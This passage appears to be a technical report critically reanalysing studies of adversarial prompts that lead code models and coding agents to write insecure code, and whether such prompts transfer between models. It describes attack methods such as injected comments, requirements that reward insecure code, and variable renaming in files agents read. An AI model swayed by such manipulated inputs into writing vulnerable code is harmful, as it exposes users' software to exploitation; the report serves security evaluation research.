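| CodeT5+ | – | 1.00 (0.81) | 0.78 (3.03) | 0.65 (1.76) |
| CodeLlama | 0.95 (1.24) | – | 0.82 (3.75) | 0.70 (2.19) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.65 (0.33) | 0.68 (0.27) | – | 0.90 (0.58) |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 (0.57) | 0.62 (0.46) | 0.85 (1.72) | – |

The two sets of numbers can differ because the transfer test used only prompts that had passed the 25% threshold. The paper does not give the number of those prompts or their success rates, so readers can't recalculate the published ratios. Few prompts may have passed for the open models CodeT5+ and CodeLlama, which averaged below 25% on every technique and every type of flaw.

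At least one ratio also seems too high. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote vulnerable code in 100% of the direct-instruction trials, so all of those prompts were selected. For every 100 trials of each technique, the selected prompts therefore account for at least 100 failures by GPT-3.5-Turbo. CodeLlama failed in 20%, 0% and 20.4% of trials on the three techniques, or about 40 times in all 300 trials. The ratio from GPT-3.5-Turbo to CodeLlama should then be at most about 0.40, but the published value is 0.68. This assumes that both models received the same prompts in the main experiment, which the paper does not state outright.

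The success rates are inconsistent. Del Orbe and colleagues divided the trials equally among techniques and types of flaw, so averaging over either should give the same result. But for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average is 71.7% over techniques and 49.6% over types of flaw. For CodeT5+, the averages are 20.0% and 12.2%.

Del Orbe and colleagues also report that every ratio was significantly above a "50% chance baseline". A 50% baseline makes sense for two equally likely outcomes, but a ratio of two failure rates has no such chance level and can be greater than 1. Without transfer, the expected ratio is the target's failure rate on neutral prompts divided by the source's failure rate on its own prompts. CodeLlama failed on 12% of neutral prompts, so with CodeLlama as the target and a source rate of 25%, the ratio would be 0.48 even if the source's prompts had no special effect. GPT-4 failed on none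 of the neutral prompts, so its expected ratio as a target is zero.

Neutral prompts are not the best controls here, though. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on 68.7% of adversarial prompts in general, whichever model they had worked on before. With a ratio of 0.78, prompts from CodeT5+ would reach that level on GPT-3.5-Turbo only if they succeeded 88% of the time on CodeT5+. If they succeeded less often, they did worse on GPT-3.5-Turbo than an average adversarial prompt. The paper describes ratios above 0.60 as high transfer, but this one could go with a negative excess. (It also states that 83% of the ratios are above 0.60. The table has 11 of 12, or 92%.)

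The experiment shows that explicitly asking for insecure code works on several models, but it does not show that prompts that succeed on one model are more likely than other adversarial prompts to succeed on another.

### How certain the result is

Programs generated from the same prompt are not independent evidence. If a prompt nearly always leads to a flaw, a second program from it adds little information. Miller warns that a standard error calculated as if all the answers were independent is therefore wrong. On one reading-comprehension test with groups of related questions, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

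*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the problem, called the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(K-1)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between samples from the same prompt, and K is the number of samples per prompt. With K = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 1,000 programs from 200 prompts provide about as much information as 333 independent programs.

Del Orbe and colleagues report an average adversarial rate of 37.4%, plus or minus 2.3 points. This interval is probably too narrow. Treating every trial as independent gives almost the same margin, 2.2 points, which suggests that they did not account for repeated use of the same prompts.

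A simple solution is to resample whole prompts, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the original n, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the programs from each drawn prompt, for the source and the target together.
3. Draw from the control prompts separately in the same way.
4. Calculate the rate, the ratio and the excess.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

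*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples in this way. *MisleadQA* uses 10,000 repetitions and draws the same items for all models each time, so a hard item affects every model.

This method needs a reasonable number of prompts. In the four-prompt example, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.20 to 1.00. The interval for the target's rate has no width, because each prompt has one vulnerable program and every draw gives 20%. This false precision comes from having only four prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) also tests a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the items within each group and gives more cautious intervals. It would give the interval for the target's rate some width, but it can't make up for having so few prompts. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*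 (2025) recommends against the usual intervals for smaller datasets and uses a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

Different prompts may also be related. Hajipour and colleagues had hundreds of prompts, but these came from only 14 sets of four examples. Resampling individual prompts shows how the result might vary with other prompts from those examples, but not with new examples. Estimating variation across new examples requires resampling all the prompts from each set together, and 14 sets is a small sample.

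More samples per prompt help only up to a point. In an example by Miller, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one sample per question to four halves the variance of the average score. Even unlimited samples would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After the first few samples, a researcher with a fixed budget usually learns more from new prompts.

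Large tables are also likely to contain false positives. Ten models give 90 cross-model cells, and at the usual 5% significance level, four or five of them would appear to show transfer by chance even if there were none. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons, including those the researcher does not plan to report.

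## What the CodeGen and ChatGPT test found

*CodeLMSec Benchmark*, an IEEE conference paper published by Hajipour and colleagues in 2024, appears to report the first direct test of whether prompts that elicit insecure code transfer between code models. The two models it tested are now obsolete. One was the 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, an open-source model. The other was ChatGPT's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which OpenAI shut down on September 13, 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page, so outsiders can no longer repeat that half of the test.

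Each model generated five programs for every prompt in both lists, at a temperature of 0.6, and CodeQL checked the programs. The table gives the number of vulnerable programs, which Hajipour also reports in the thesis.

| Language | Source of the prompts | CodeGen as target | ChatGPT as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | CodeGen (309 prompts) | 466 of 1,545 (30%) | 617 of 1,545 (40%) |
| Python | ChatGPT (410 prompts) | 707 of 2,050 (34%) | 1,659 of 2,050 (81%) |
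| C | CodeGen (235 prompts) | 650 of 1,175 (55%) | 578 of 1,175 (49%) |
| C | ChatGPT (191 prompts) | 494 of 955 (52%) | 840 of 955 (88%) |

The researchers conclude that the prompts are transferable, because prompts from one model led the other to write many vulnerable programs. Their finding is weaker than transfer as this report defines it, because the experiment had no control prompts.

### Same-model rates are usually higher

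Hajipour and colleagues also observe that the prompts lead to more vulnerable programs on their own source model "in most cases". One way to check this is to compare the two models on the same prompts, across each row of the table. The source model fails more often in three of the four rows. The exception is CodeGen's Python list, on which ChatGPT fails 40% of the time and CodeGen 30%.

The other way to compare the results is to read down a column within one language, which shows how one target model does on its own prompts and on the other model's. ChatGPT fails about twice as often on its own prompts as on CodeGen's in both languages. CodeGen fails slightly more often on its own prompts in C (55% against 52%) but slightly less often in Python (30% against 34%). Hajipour writes that ChatGPT's prompts "in most cases" produce a higher share of vulnerable programs on CodeGen than CodeGen's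 own prompts. In the overall figures, that holds for Python but not for C.

CodeGen's differences in Python and C, 4 points each, could both be due to chance. If programs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin is about 5 points for Python and about 7 points for C. ChatGPT's differences of 41 and 39 points are far larger than any such margin.

A transfer ratio would hide much of this. In Python, the ratio is 1.32 from CodeGen to ChatGPT, which looks like more than complete transfer, but 0.43 from ChatGPT to CodeGen. The gap comes mostly from ChatGPT's 81% on its own prompts, which is in the denominator of the second ratio.

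### Separating target, prompts and matching

Three things can raise a rate in the table. The target may write vulnerable code often whatever the prompt. The prompts may be strong, meaning that they lead most models to fail. And there may be an extra effect when the source and the target are the same model, called the matching effect here. A simple way to write this is

$$R_{s \to t} = m + a_t + b_s + c_{st}$$

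where m is the average rate, a<sub>t</sub> is the part due to the target, b<sub>s</sub> is the part due to the prompts, and c<sub>st</sub> is what remains for that particular pair.

To isolate the matching effect, add the two same-model rates and subtract the two cross-model rates:

$$M = (R_{A \to A} + R_{B \to B}) - (R_{A \to B} + R_{B \to A})$$

Each sum contains each target once and each list of prompts once, so the parts due to the target and the prompts cancel in the subtraction. M is (30.2 + 80.9) − (39.9 + 34.5), or about 37 points, for Python and about 42 points for C. Because these figures are totals over two models, same-model rates are on average 18 points higher than cross-model rates in Python and 21 points higher in C.

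| Part | Python | C |
|---|---|---|
| Target: ChatGPT's average rate minus CodeGen's | 28 points | 15 points |
| Prompts: average rate on ChatGPT's list minus CodeGen's | 23 points | 18 points |
| Matching effect, M | 37 points | 42 points |

Assuming the same correlation as before, the margins for M are about 7 points in Python and 10 in C. The matching effect is also clearly positive when M is calculated with odds instead of percentage points. M is then a ratio, where 1 would mean no matching effect, and it equals 5.2 for Python and 8.7 for C.

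The existence of a matching effect is much more certain than its size relative to the effects of the target model and the prompt source. In each language, only ChatGPT on its own prompts stands out with a higher rate. The other three rates lie between 30% and 40% in Python and between 49% and 55% in C. Because that one high rate enters every row of the table above, it makes ChatGPT look like a failure-prone target, makes its prompts look strong, and accounts for most of the matching effect.

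The four failure rates fit two explanations equally well. Both models may fail 18 points more often on their own Python prompts, while ChatGPT's prompts also raise both models' failure rates by 23 points, which hides the advantage of CodeGen's prompts on CodeGen. Alternatively, using a model's own prompts may make hardly any difference for CodeGen and a very large one for ChatGPT.

Testing both models on prompts found with other models helps show how much of a result is due to the model being tested. Hajipour and colleagues ran CodeGen and ChatGPT on their benchmark of 280 prompts, which they found with GPT-4 and Code Llama-34B. In Python, CodeGen wrote 544 vulnerable programs out of 1,000 and ChatGPT wrote 567, a difference of 2 percentage points. In C, the counts were 203 and 256 out of 400, a difference of 13 points. ChatGPT's 81% on its own Python prompts therefore probably doesn't mean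 it was much less secure than CodeGen in general.

The benchmark is an imperfect check. It used a temperature of 0.2 and allowed 512 tokens per program, while the transfer test used 0.6 and 150 tokens. GPT-4 also comes from the same company as ChatGPT, so its prompts may expose ChatGPT's weaknesses better than CodeGen's. However, that would make ChatGPT look worse, and the Python difference is small anyway.

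Models can react differently to the same prompt even when it wasn't found by searching for failures. *LLMSecCode* (2024) tried four prompt wordings on CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, using 121 tasks from a security benchmark. The wording that gave DeepSeek Coder its highest share of secure answers gave CodeLlama its lowest. Some of the differences may be chance, because each model wrote only one answer per task. Still, the result makes it less surprising that a list of prompts can produce insecure code unusually often in one model and at an ordinary rate in another.

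### Which flaws carried over

Hajipour also breaks the results down by type of flaw. The table below gives the numbers of vulnerable programs for seven of the types.

| Type of flaw | CodeGen's prompts: CodeGen | CodeGen's prompts: ChatGPT | ChatGPT's prompts: CodeGen | ChatGPT's prompts: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22), Python | 75 | 60 | 26 | 48 |
| Command injection (CWE-78), Python | 5 | 25 | 37 | 98 |
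| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), Python | 145 | 186 | 211 | 395 |
| Code injection (CWE-94), Python | 0 | 0 | 38 | 109 |
| Open redirect (CWE-601), Python | 31 | 43 | 69 | 240 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476), C | 199 | 98 | 143 | 137 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), C | 110 | 101 | 74 | 204 |

The number of prompts behind each count is unknown, so the counts can't be turned into rates. The two models' counts on the same list can still be compared fairly, because both models completed the same prompts.

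Code injection, in which a program runs text from a user as code, is the most striking case. In the transfer test, CodeGen's own prompts never led it to write code with this flaw, but ChatGPT's prompts led it to write 38 such programs. A researcher who had searched only CodeGen might have wrongly concluded that it didn't have this weakness.

Command injection is similar but less extreme. CodeGen's prompts led CodeGen to write only 5 programs with this flaw, but led ChatGPT to write 25. So a prompt that rarely causes a flaw in the model it came from can cause it more often in another. But for open redirects, whether the prompts came from the model being tested seems to matter a lot. With its own prompts, ChatGPT wrote 3.5 times as many as CodeGen, but with CodeGen's prompts it wrote only 1.4 times as many.

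In C, CodeGen did worse than ChatGPT on CodeGen's prompts because of one type of flaw, the null pointer dereference. This happens when a program uses a memory address that may be empty, for example because it requested memory without checking that the request succeeded. On CodeGen's prompts, CodeGen wrote 199 programs with this flaw and ChatGPT wrote 98. Without them, ChatGPT would have had more vulnerable programs than CodeGen, 480 against 451. On ChatGPT's prompts, CodeGen also wrote slightly more programs with this flaw than ChatGPT did, although it wrote far fewer vulnerable C programs overall. This looks like a weakness of CodeGen that depends little on which model the prompts came from.

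CodeQL also flagged flaws outside the thirteen types the researchers were looking for. These account for 22% of the vulnerable Python programs and 28% of the vulnerable C programs that CodeGen produced on its own prompts. Excluding them reduces the matching effect from 37 to 31 points in Python and from 42 to 30 in C, so most of the effect comes from flaws that the prompts were meant to cause.

### Could CodeQL have created the difference?

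Hajipour's manual check confirmed 135 of 140 flagged programs, so few of the flags were false alarms. The check didn't measure how many vulnerable programs CodeQL missed, and there could be many. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested three methods for making models write safer code and found that static analyzers overestimated security by 7 to 21 times. That figure comes from other models and methods, so it can't be used to correct the CodeLMSec results, but the absolute rates in the transfer test are probably too low.

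CodeQL may also have missed more of CodeGen's flaws than of ChatGPT's. CodeGen solved 29.3% of the tasks on HumanEval, a standard test of working code, while ChatGPT solved 73.2%, according to figures that Hajipour cites. If more of CodeGen's programs were too broken for CodeQL to analyze, they would have counted as free of flaws. The researchers removed broken programs during the search, but the transfer table contains exactly five programs for every prompt, which suggests that they did not remove them there.

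Such an error would change the comparison between the two models more than it would change the matching effect. If CodeQL had missed half of CodeGen's vulnerable Python programs on both lists, CodeGen's true rates would be 60% and 69% instead of 30% and 34%, and it would be less secure than ChatGPT on CodeGen's prompts. The matching effect would still be about 32 points, because CodeGen's two rates would remain close together.

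### How selection raises a measured rate

The researchers kept only prompts on which the source model had failed at least once. This selection alone can produce a large gap between same-model and cross-model rates.

A researcher has 1,000 candidate prompts. The source model writes vulnerable code 50% of the time on 200 strong prompts and 5% of the time on the other 800, the weak ones, for an average of 14%. The researcher samples five programs from the model for each prompt, and about 700 of the 5,000 programs are vulnerable. The researcher then keeps every prompt that produced at least one vulnerable program.

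The final list contains 194 of the 200 strong prompts and 181 of the 800 weak ones, so nearly half of its 375 prompts are weak. Many weak prompts pass because even a prompt that produces a vulnerable program 5% of the time has a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

All 700 vulnerable programs came from prompts on the list, since one vulnerable program is enough to keep a prompt. If the researcher reuses the programs from the search, the source model's rate is 700 out of 1,875, or 37%. If the researcher draws five new programs from each prompt, the 194 strong prompts produce about 485 vulnerable programs and the 181 weak ones about 45, so the rate is 530 out of 1,875, or 28%.

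The rise from 14% to 28% is real because the list contains a larger share of prompts that are strong for this model. The further rise to 37% is an artifact of the search, in which every weak prompt on the list produced at least one vulnerable program. Most of those weak prompts will not produce one when run again.

The rate on a second model depends on whether the same prompts are strong for it. If its weaknesses are identical to the source's, its rate is also 28%. If it has the same mix of strong and weak prompts, but which ones are strong is unrelated to the source, its rate is 14%, the same as for prompts picked at random. Reusing the search programs would make even a model with identical weaknesses look 9 points safer than the source.

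Drawing more programs per prompt during the search reduces the illusion but lets in more weak prompts. The table compares searches with five programs per prompt and with fifteen, the number Hajipour and colleagues used.

| Programs measured | Search with 5 per prompt | Search with 15 per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, all candidate prompts | 14% | 14% |
| Source model, kept prompts, programs from the search | 37% | 22% |
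| Source model, kept prompts, new programs | 28% | 19% |
| Target with identical weaknesses, kept prompts | 28% | 19% |
| Target with unrelated weaknesses, kept prompts | 14% | 14% |

### Did the researchers draw new programs?

Neither the conference paper nor Hajipour's thesis states whether the researchers generated new same-model programs for the transfer test. Both report five programs per prompt, and the search had produced fifteen, so the researchers either generated five more or used five of those fifteen. The description of the experiment mentions only the runs in which each model completed the other's prompts, so the same-model results may have come from the search.

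Fortunately, reuse can't explain much of the gap. A prompt that fails with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)<sup>15</sup> of producing no vulnerable program in the search, in which case the researchers discard it. In new samples, it would still have failed at rate p. Reusing the search programs ignores these lost failures, and so it inflates the rate by

$$\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)^{15}}{S}$$

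where S is the share of candidate prompts that the researchers kept. The quantity p(1 − p)<sup>15</sup> is small for every p. It is close to zero for strong prompts, which almost always pass, and for prompts that hardly ever fail. Its maximum is 0.024, at a failure rate of about 6%.

The search could produce at most 750 Python openings per model. The researchers kept 309 from CodeGen and 410 from ChatGPT, so S is at least 41% and 55%. Reuse therefore adds at most about 6 points to CodeGen's Python rate on its own prompts and 4 points to ChatGPT's. Together that is 10 of the 37 points of the matching effect. In C, where each model could produce at most 300 openings, the limit is 7 of 42 points. (This assumes that the programs from a prompt are independent and that the researchers did not choose the five according to whether they were vulnerable.)

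### How much selection raised the same-model rates

Even with new programs, selection concentrates a model's failures in a shorter list of prompts. The results from before selection give a rough idea of how strong this effect was. In the smaller search, FS-Code produced 501 vulnerable Python programs from ChatGPT and 124 from CodeGen. The researchers had removed duplicates, leaving at most 1,250 programs from each model, so the rates were at least about 40% and 10%. The thesis gives 608 and 186 because it includes two more types of flaw, but the rates hardly change.

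If the discarded openings had produced no vulnerable programs, every vulnerable program would have come from the openings that remained. The expected rate on the final list would then be the rate before selection divided by the share of openings kept.

| Source and language | Rate before selection | Share of openings kept | Expected rate | Measured same-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | 10% | 41% | 24% | 30% |
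| ChatGPT, Python | 40% | 55% | 73% | 81% |
| CodeGen, C | 28% | 78% | 36% | 55% |
| ChatGPT, C | 46% | 64% | 73% | 88% |

This is only an estimate, since the first two columns of figures come from different runs and are both minimums. In Python, ChatGPT's rate rises by 41 points, from 40% to 81%, and selection could account for an estimated 33 of them.

The estimate is too low in every row, especially for CodeGen in C. Duplicates may be the reason. If a prompt led to the same vulnerable program five times, the search counted it once, but the transfer test seems to have counted it five times. A model that repeats itself would therefore have a lower rate in the search even if its behavior had not changed.

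ChatGPT did write vulnerable code 81% of the time on those prompts. But the researchers had already removed up to 45% of ChatGPT's openings from the list because it had completed them without a flaw. This filtering inflated ChatGPT's rate, and would have inflated CodeGen's 34% on the same list only where the two models share weaknesses.

### What the missing control prompts leave undecided

The researchers ran only the selected openings on the other model, although they had the full set from before selection. Without each target's rate on the other model's full set for comparison, the cross-model rates of 34% to 52% are compatible with strong transfer, no transfer, or even a negative effect.

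The closest substitute is each target's failure rate on its own openings before selection, and the results conflict between the two directions. ChatGPT failed on 40% of programs from CodeGen's Python prompts and at least 40% from its own unselected openings, so there is no sign of transfer from CodeGen to ChatGPT. The C rates are almost as close, at 49% and at least 46%. CodeGen failed on 34% of programs from ChatGPT's Python prompts but only about 10% from its own unselected openings. In C, the rates are 52% and about 28%. Taken at face value, these differences of about 24 points suggest substantial transfer from ChatGPT to CodeGen.

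That conclusion would be premature because the openings had different authors. ChatGPT was instructed to include detailed comments in its openings, and it may have described riskier tasks. If so, CodeGen might have failed on a third of the programs from ChatGPT's openings whether or not ChatGPT had failed on them. Removing duplicates and broken programs also lowered the count from the search, perhaps more for CodeGen than for ChatGPT.

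The matching effect has the same problem, since it could come from selection or from each model having written its own list. Running all of the unselected openings on both models would distinguish these explanations. If each model already failed more often on its own unselected openings, authorship would explain at least part of the effect. If the effect appeared only after selection, it would come from the two models failing on different prompts.

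The published numbers put an upper limit on transfer if the control is a random sample of all the openings. The researchers kept at least 55% of ChatGPT's Python openings, and CodeGen failed on 34% of its attempts at these. If it had never failed on the discarded openings, its failure rate over all of them would have been about 19%, and the excess due to selection would be 16 points. The excess would be zero if CodeGen failed just as often on the discarded openings. The table gives the limit for each pair.

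| Source → target | Cross-model rate | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen → ChatGPT, Python | 40% | 23 points |
| ChatGPT → CodeGen, Python | 34% | 16 points |
| CodeGen → ChatGPT, C | 49% | 11 points |
| ChatGPT → CodeGen, C | 52% | 19 points |

The true values are probably well below these limits, because the target model is unlikely to always write secure code for the prompts that the other model completed safely. Most of each cross-model rate must therefore come from the target's usual behavior on prompts of this kind, including those the other model completed safely.

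## Results on newer models and coding agents

The CodeGen and ChatGPT test used prompts that the models had written themselves. In most later transfer tests, researchers change a prompt until one model writes insecure code, then give the changed prompt to other models. The unchanged prompt works as a control only if the researchers also run it on the target model.

### A comment that works on another model

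Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, did have this control. Their system, INSEC, places one short comment above the line the model has to complete. An automated search, using only the model's output, finds a comment that makes a given model write one type of flaw more often. The researchers covered 16 types of flaw in five programming languages and sampled 100 completions per task. They checked the code with CodeQL, which was right 98% of the time according to a manual review.

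They then took comments found on two open models, StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B, and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

| Comment added to the prompt | Vulnerable-code rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Found on StarCoder-3B | 55% |
| Found on CodeLlama-7B | 59% |
| Found on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself | 73% |

The comments found on the other models raised the rate by 33 and 37 points, compared with 51 points for comments found on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself. The transferred comments therefore had about two-thirds to three-quarters of the effect.

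Some of this transfer may be due to the researchers' own wording rather than to the search on another model. The search started from comments they had designed, and on StarCoder-3B these alone gave a rate of about 50%, compared with 80% for the finished comments. Without the same figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, it is unclear how much their wording contributed to the transfer.

### Tasks with an extra requirement

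*Usability as a Weapon* (May 2026) tests four newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, GPT-5.1-chat and GPT-5.2-chat. Its system, U-SPLOIT, adds a realistic requirement to a task that the model already solves correctly and securely. The researchers started with 75 tasks, three for each of 25 types of flaw. Most came from existing benchmarks, but an AI model wrote 22. DeepSeek solved the fewest tasks securely (37) and Gemini the most (55).

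For each solved task, Gemini examined the secure program and worked out what an insecure one would offer instead, such as shorter code. It then wrote a requirement that rewards the insecure version. There are three kinds of requirement:

- a new feature, which a secure program could also provide
- a constraint on the program's design, such as simpler code or lower latency
- flexibility that conflicts with security, so that no program can offer it and stay secure

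An attempt succeeded if the new program worked but failed a security test that the original program had passed. If the existing tests found nothing, Gemini could write a new test to expose a difference between the two programs. GPT-5.2-chat, acting as a judge, rejected openly malicious requirements. The researchers also checked 60 of the successful feature and constraint tasks by hand, and 59 fitted the definitions.

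For the transfer test, the researchers used the 33 tasks that all four models had originally solved securely. They gave each target model the requirements that had worked on the source model and counted the transfer as successful if at least one worked again.

| Added requirement | Same model, up to three rounds | Same model, first round | Transfer to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | 82–86% | 51% | mostly 25–45% |
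| Design constraint | 56–61% | about 40% | 5–16% (from DeepSeek) |
| Flexibility over security | 92–98% | 83% | above 87% (from DeepSeek) |

The first-round figure for design constraints is an estimate, calculated as the average final rate minus the reported 19.5-point gain from further rounds. The best result for new features in the paper's text is 61%, with prompts transferred from Gemini to GPT-5.2-chat.

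For new features and design constraints, the gap of about 50 points between the same-model and transfer columns overstates the effect of changing the model. On the source model, U-SPLOIT could write new requirements for up to three rounds and needed only one to work, while the targets received no new requirements. The first-round rates are a fairer comparison, and they reduce the gap considerably.

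The tasks also differ. The same-model rates cover every task that the given model had solved, while the transfer rates cover only tasks that all four models had solved, which may be harder to disturb. Each transfer rate is probably based on fewer than 33 tasks. A rate of 61.1% is impossible with 33 tasks but fits 11 of 18, and 5.0% fits 1 of 20. Presumably the researchers counted only tasks on which the source model had failed. With 11 successes in 18 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 80%.

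Undetected flaws may explain part of the difference in transfer between the three kinds of requirement. On Gemini, the newly written tests accounted for 56% of the successes with design constraints, 37% with new features and 9% with flexibility. The researchers do not state whether Gemini also wrote new tests for the target models' programs. If it didn't, they would have missed the most flaws for design constraints, where transfer was lowest, and the fewest for flexibility, where it was highest.

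Success on one model shows little sign of predicting success on another, even when transfer rates are compared with first-round rates. When U-SPLOIT wrote new features for a model and tried them once, they worked in 51% of cases. Features that had already succeeded on one model had success rates of mostly 25% to 45% on another. This comparison is slightly biased against transfer, because U-SPLOIT writes each requirement in response to the source model's own solution, and the tasks are different. A better control would also test the target model on the requirements that failed on the source model.

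The high transfer rates for flexibility requirements provide little evidence about shared coding weaknesses, because no secure program can meet such a requirement. Any model that does what the task asks must write insecure code. The researchers conclude that models share a tendency to put usefulness before security. This conclusion is reasonable, but the result is closer to Del Orbe and colleagues' direct requests for insecure code than to an ordinary mistake.

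The design has two advantages over the CodeGen and ChatGPT test. One model, Gemini, wrote all the requirements, so the results do not depend on differences in style between source models. Every target had also solved the unaltered tasks securely, so its failures probably come from the added requirements.

### Renamed variables in files that agents read

*NameTrap* (October 2026) tests coding agents. The researchers took Python files from popular GitHub projects and deleted the lines that Bandit or Semgrep flagged, leaving a gap for an agent to fill. A coding agent then renamed variables and functions in the rest of the file to make one type of flaw more likely, without changing what the program does. After each round of renaming, a fresh session filled the gap. The researchers allowed up to ten rounds, kept the first version that led to the flaw, and tested it in new sessions. The published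 percentages are consistent with ten attempts per file.

The tests covered ten models in three agents: OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. The four types of flaw were command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography (CWE-327) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may control. Same-model rates ranged from 5% to 75%. The agent also made a large difference. Gemma-4-31B wrote the intended flaw in 75% of attempts in OpenCode, 30% in Claude Code and 12% in Codex.

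For the transfer test, the researchers gave each model's files to the nine other models in the same agent. With command injection, the target wrote the flaw at least once in 42 of 81 model pairs in OpenCode, 66 of 90 in Claude Code and 63 of 90 in Codex. In 68 of the 261 pairs, the target failed more often than the source.

Success rates vary widely between pairs of source and target models. In Codex, files from GPT-5.4-mini led to command injection in 10% of attempts on GPT-5.4-mini itself and 85% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In OpenCode, files from Gemma-4-26B never led to command injection on any of the ten models, including Gemma-4-26B. DeepSeek's files for weak cryptography in OpenCode worked on DeepSeek 30% of the time and never on the other nine models.

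These extremes are based on very few files. The 85% is consistent with 17 of 20 attempts on two files. The researchers had 296 files for 105 combinations of agent, model and type of flaw, an average of just under three each.

The count of pairs with at least one failure is also hard to interpret because it depends on the number of attempts, which seems to range from 10 to 90 per pair. OpenCode's lower share of successful pairs may be partly due to its smaller number of files (67, compared with 108 for Claude Code and 121 for Codex).

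Average rates avoid this problem. In the published table, the average for command injection is 18.8% when the source and target are the same model and 11.6% when they differ, with unreadable output counted as safe.

GPT-5.4-mini was the most resistant of the ten models, yet its files were the most effective against other models. It wrote command injection in only 3% of attempts on other models' files, while its own files led other models to write it in 24% of attempts on average. The high rate for its files could be chance, since it supplied only about six, but a file that misleads a resistant model may also be more likely to mislead others.

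### Files that were safe only for the source

Averages for the other three types of flaw look very different from those for command injection.

| Type of flaw | Same-model rate | Cross-model rate | Pairs with at least one failure | Pairs where the target failed more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 19% | 12% | 66% | 26% |
| Cross-site scripting | 12% | 37% | 72% | 59% |
| Weak cryptography | 27% | 35% | 72% | 50% |
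| Unsafe deserialization | 28% | 36% | 86% | 48% |

For these three types, models failed more often on files altered for other models than on files altered for themselves. This is more likely due to how the researchers chose the files than to renaming working better on models that the search had never used.

They used only files that the source model had completed ten times without the flaw before any renaming, but they describe no such check for the target models. A target model may therefore have written the flaw in some of these files even without the renaming, in which case the results would overstate the renaming's effect.

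For cross-site scripting, the researchers obtained no usable files from DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 in either OpenCode or Codex. Yet on files from other models, DeepSeek wrote the flaw in 94% of attempts in OpenCode and 83% in Codex, and Haiku did so in about 80% in both. If renaming had caused these flaws, at least one file that worked on DeepSeek or Haiku should have been easy to find. More probably, both models already wrote the flaw on most of the unaltered files, so the check left few or none to rename.

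This is plausible because the analyzers had flagged the original developers' code at each gap in the files, so the natural way to fill a gap may be insecure.

Selection raised the same-model rates in the CodeGen and ChatGPT test, but it lowered them in *NameTrap*, which first removed files on which the source model failed without any renaming. The pairs in which the target failed more often than the source are therefore not good evidence that altered files can work better on a new model.

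The check was also imperfect for the source models, because a file that leads to a flaw in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of leading to none in ten attempts.

### A rough control for one model

Even random renaming leads to some flaws, so the particular names don't cause every failure on an altered file. The researchers tried random renaming only on Qwen-3.5-27B, so it is the only model whose published results on other models' files can be compared with results on randomly renamed ones. The table below gives the model's rates of command injection.

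| Agent | Files altered for Qwen-3.5-27B | Files altered for other models | Randomly renamed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 32% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Code | 12% | 19% | 2% |
| Codex | 16% | 16% | 4% |

Other models' files led to more command injection than random renaming in Claude Code (by 17 points) and Codex (by 12 points), but less in OpenCode (by 4 points). This comparison is some evidence of transfer, and better evidence than the count of pairs with at least one failure.

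The true excess may be smaller, because the randomly renamed files had all passed the check on Qwen-3.5-27B, while the researchers report no such check for the other models' files. The random rates also come from only five to seven files per agent. A proper control would give every target three versions of the same file: unaltered, randomly renamed and deliberately renamed.

### Are related models more alike?

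Four of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 family, so the command injection results can show whether files transfer better between models in the same family. The average rate is 12.5% for the 36 pairs of different Qwen models and 11.6% for the 219 pairs from different families. On these figures alone, sharing a family seems to make little difference to transfer.

Splitting the pairs by source and target gives a slightly different picture.

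| Files from | Tested on Qwen models | Tested on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Other Qwen models | 12.5% | – |
| Qwen models | – | 5.9% |
| Models in other families | 13.9% | 15.0% |

The 15.0% excludes pairs of Gemma models, which also belong to the same family. Qwen's files did 9 points worse than files from other families on models outside the Qwen family, but only about 1 point worse on Qwen models. This 8-point difference is a matching effect like the one between CodeGen and ChatGPT, but for families instead of single models.

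This result is fragile. In OpenCode, what appears to be a single file from Qwen-3.5-4B led to command injection in all ten attempts on Qwen-3.5-122B. Without that pair, the average within the family falls to 10.0% and the matching effect to 5 points. The two Gemma models show no family advantage. Their average on each other's files is 3.3%, with no failures in five of the six pairs.

The missing check on the targets could also distort this comparison. If related models tend to fail on the same unaltered files, a file that passed the check on one Qwen model would usually pass on the others too. That would lower the rates within the family and hide some of the similarity between the models.

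### Searches guided by the target

Some attacks use the target model to find the prompt, so their success rates don't measure transfer to other models. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also renames variables in shared code and makes other changes that preserve the program's behavior. Its search is guided by the target model's confidence in its own output. On CWEval's Python tasks, the attack got models to write working but vulnerable code in up to 67% of cases.

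Štorek and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need prompts that transfer between models. Companies tend to settle on a few coding assistants and models, so an attacker could set up the same assistant and search for prompts on it directly.

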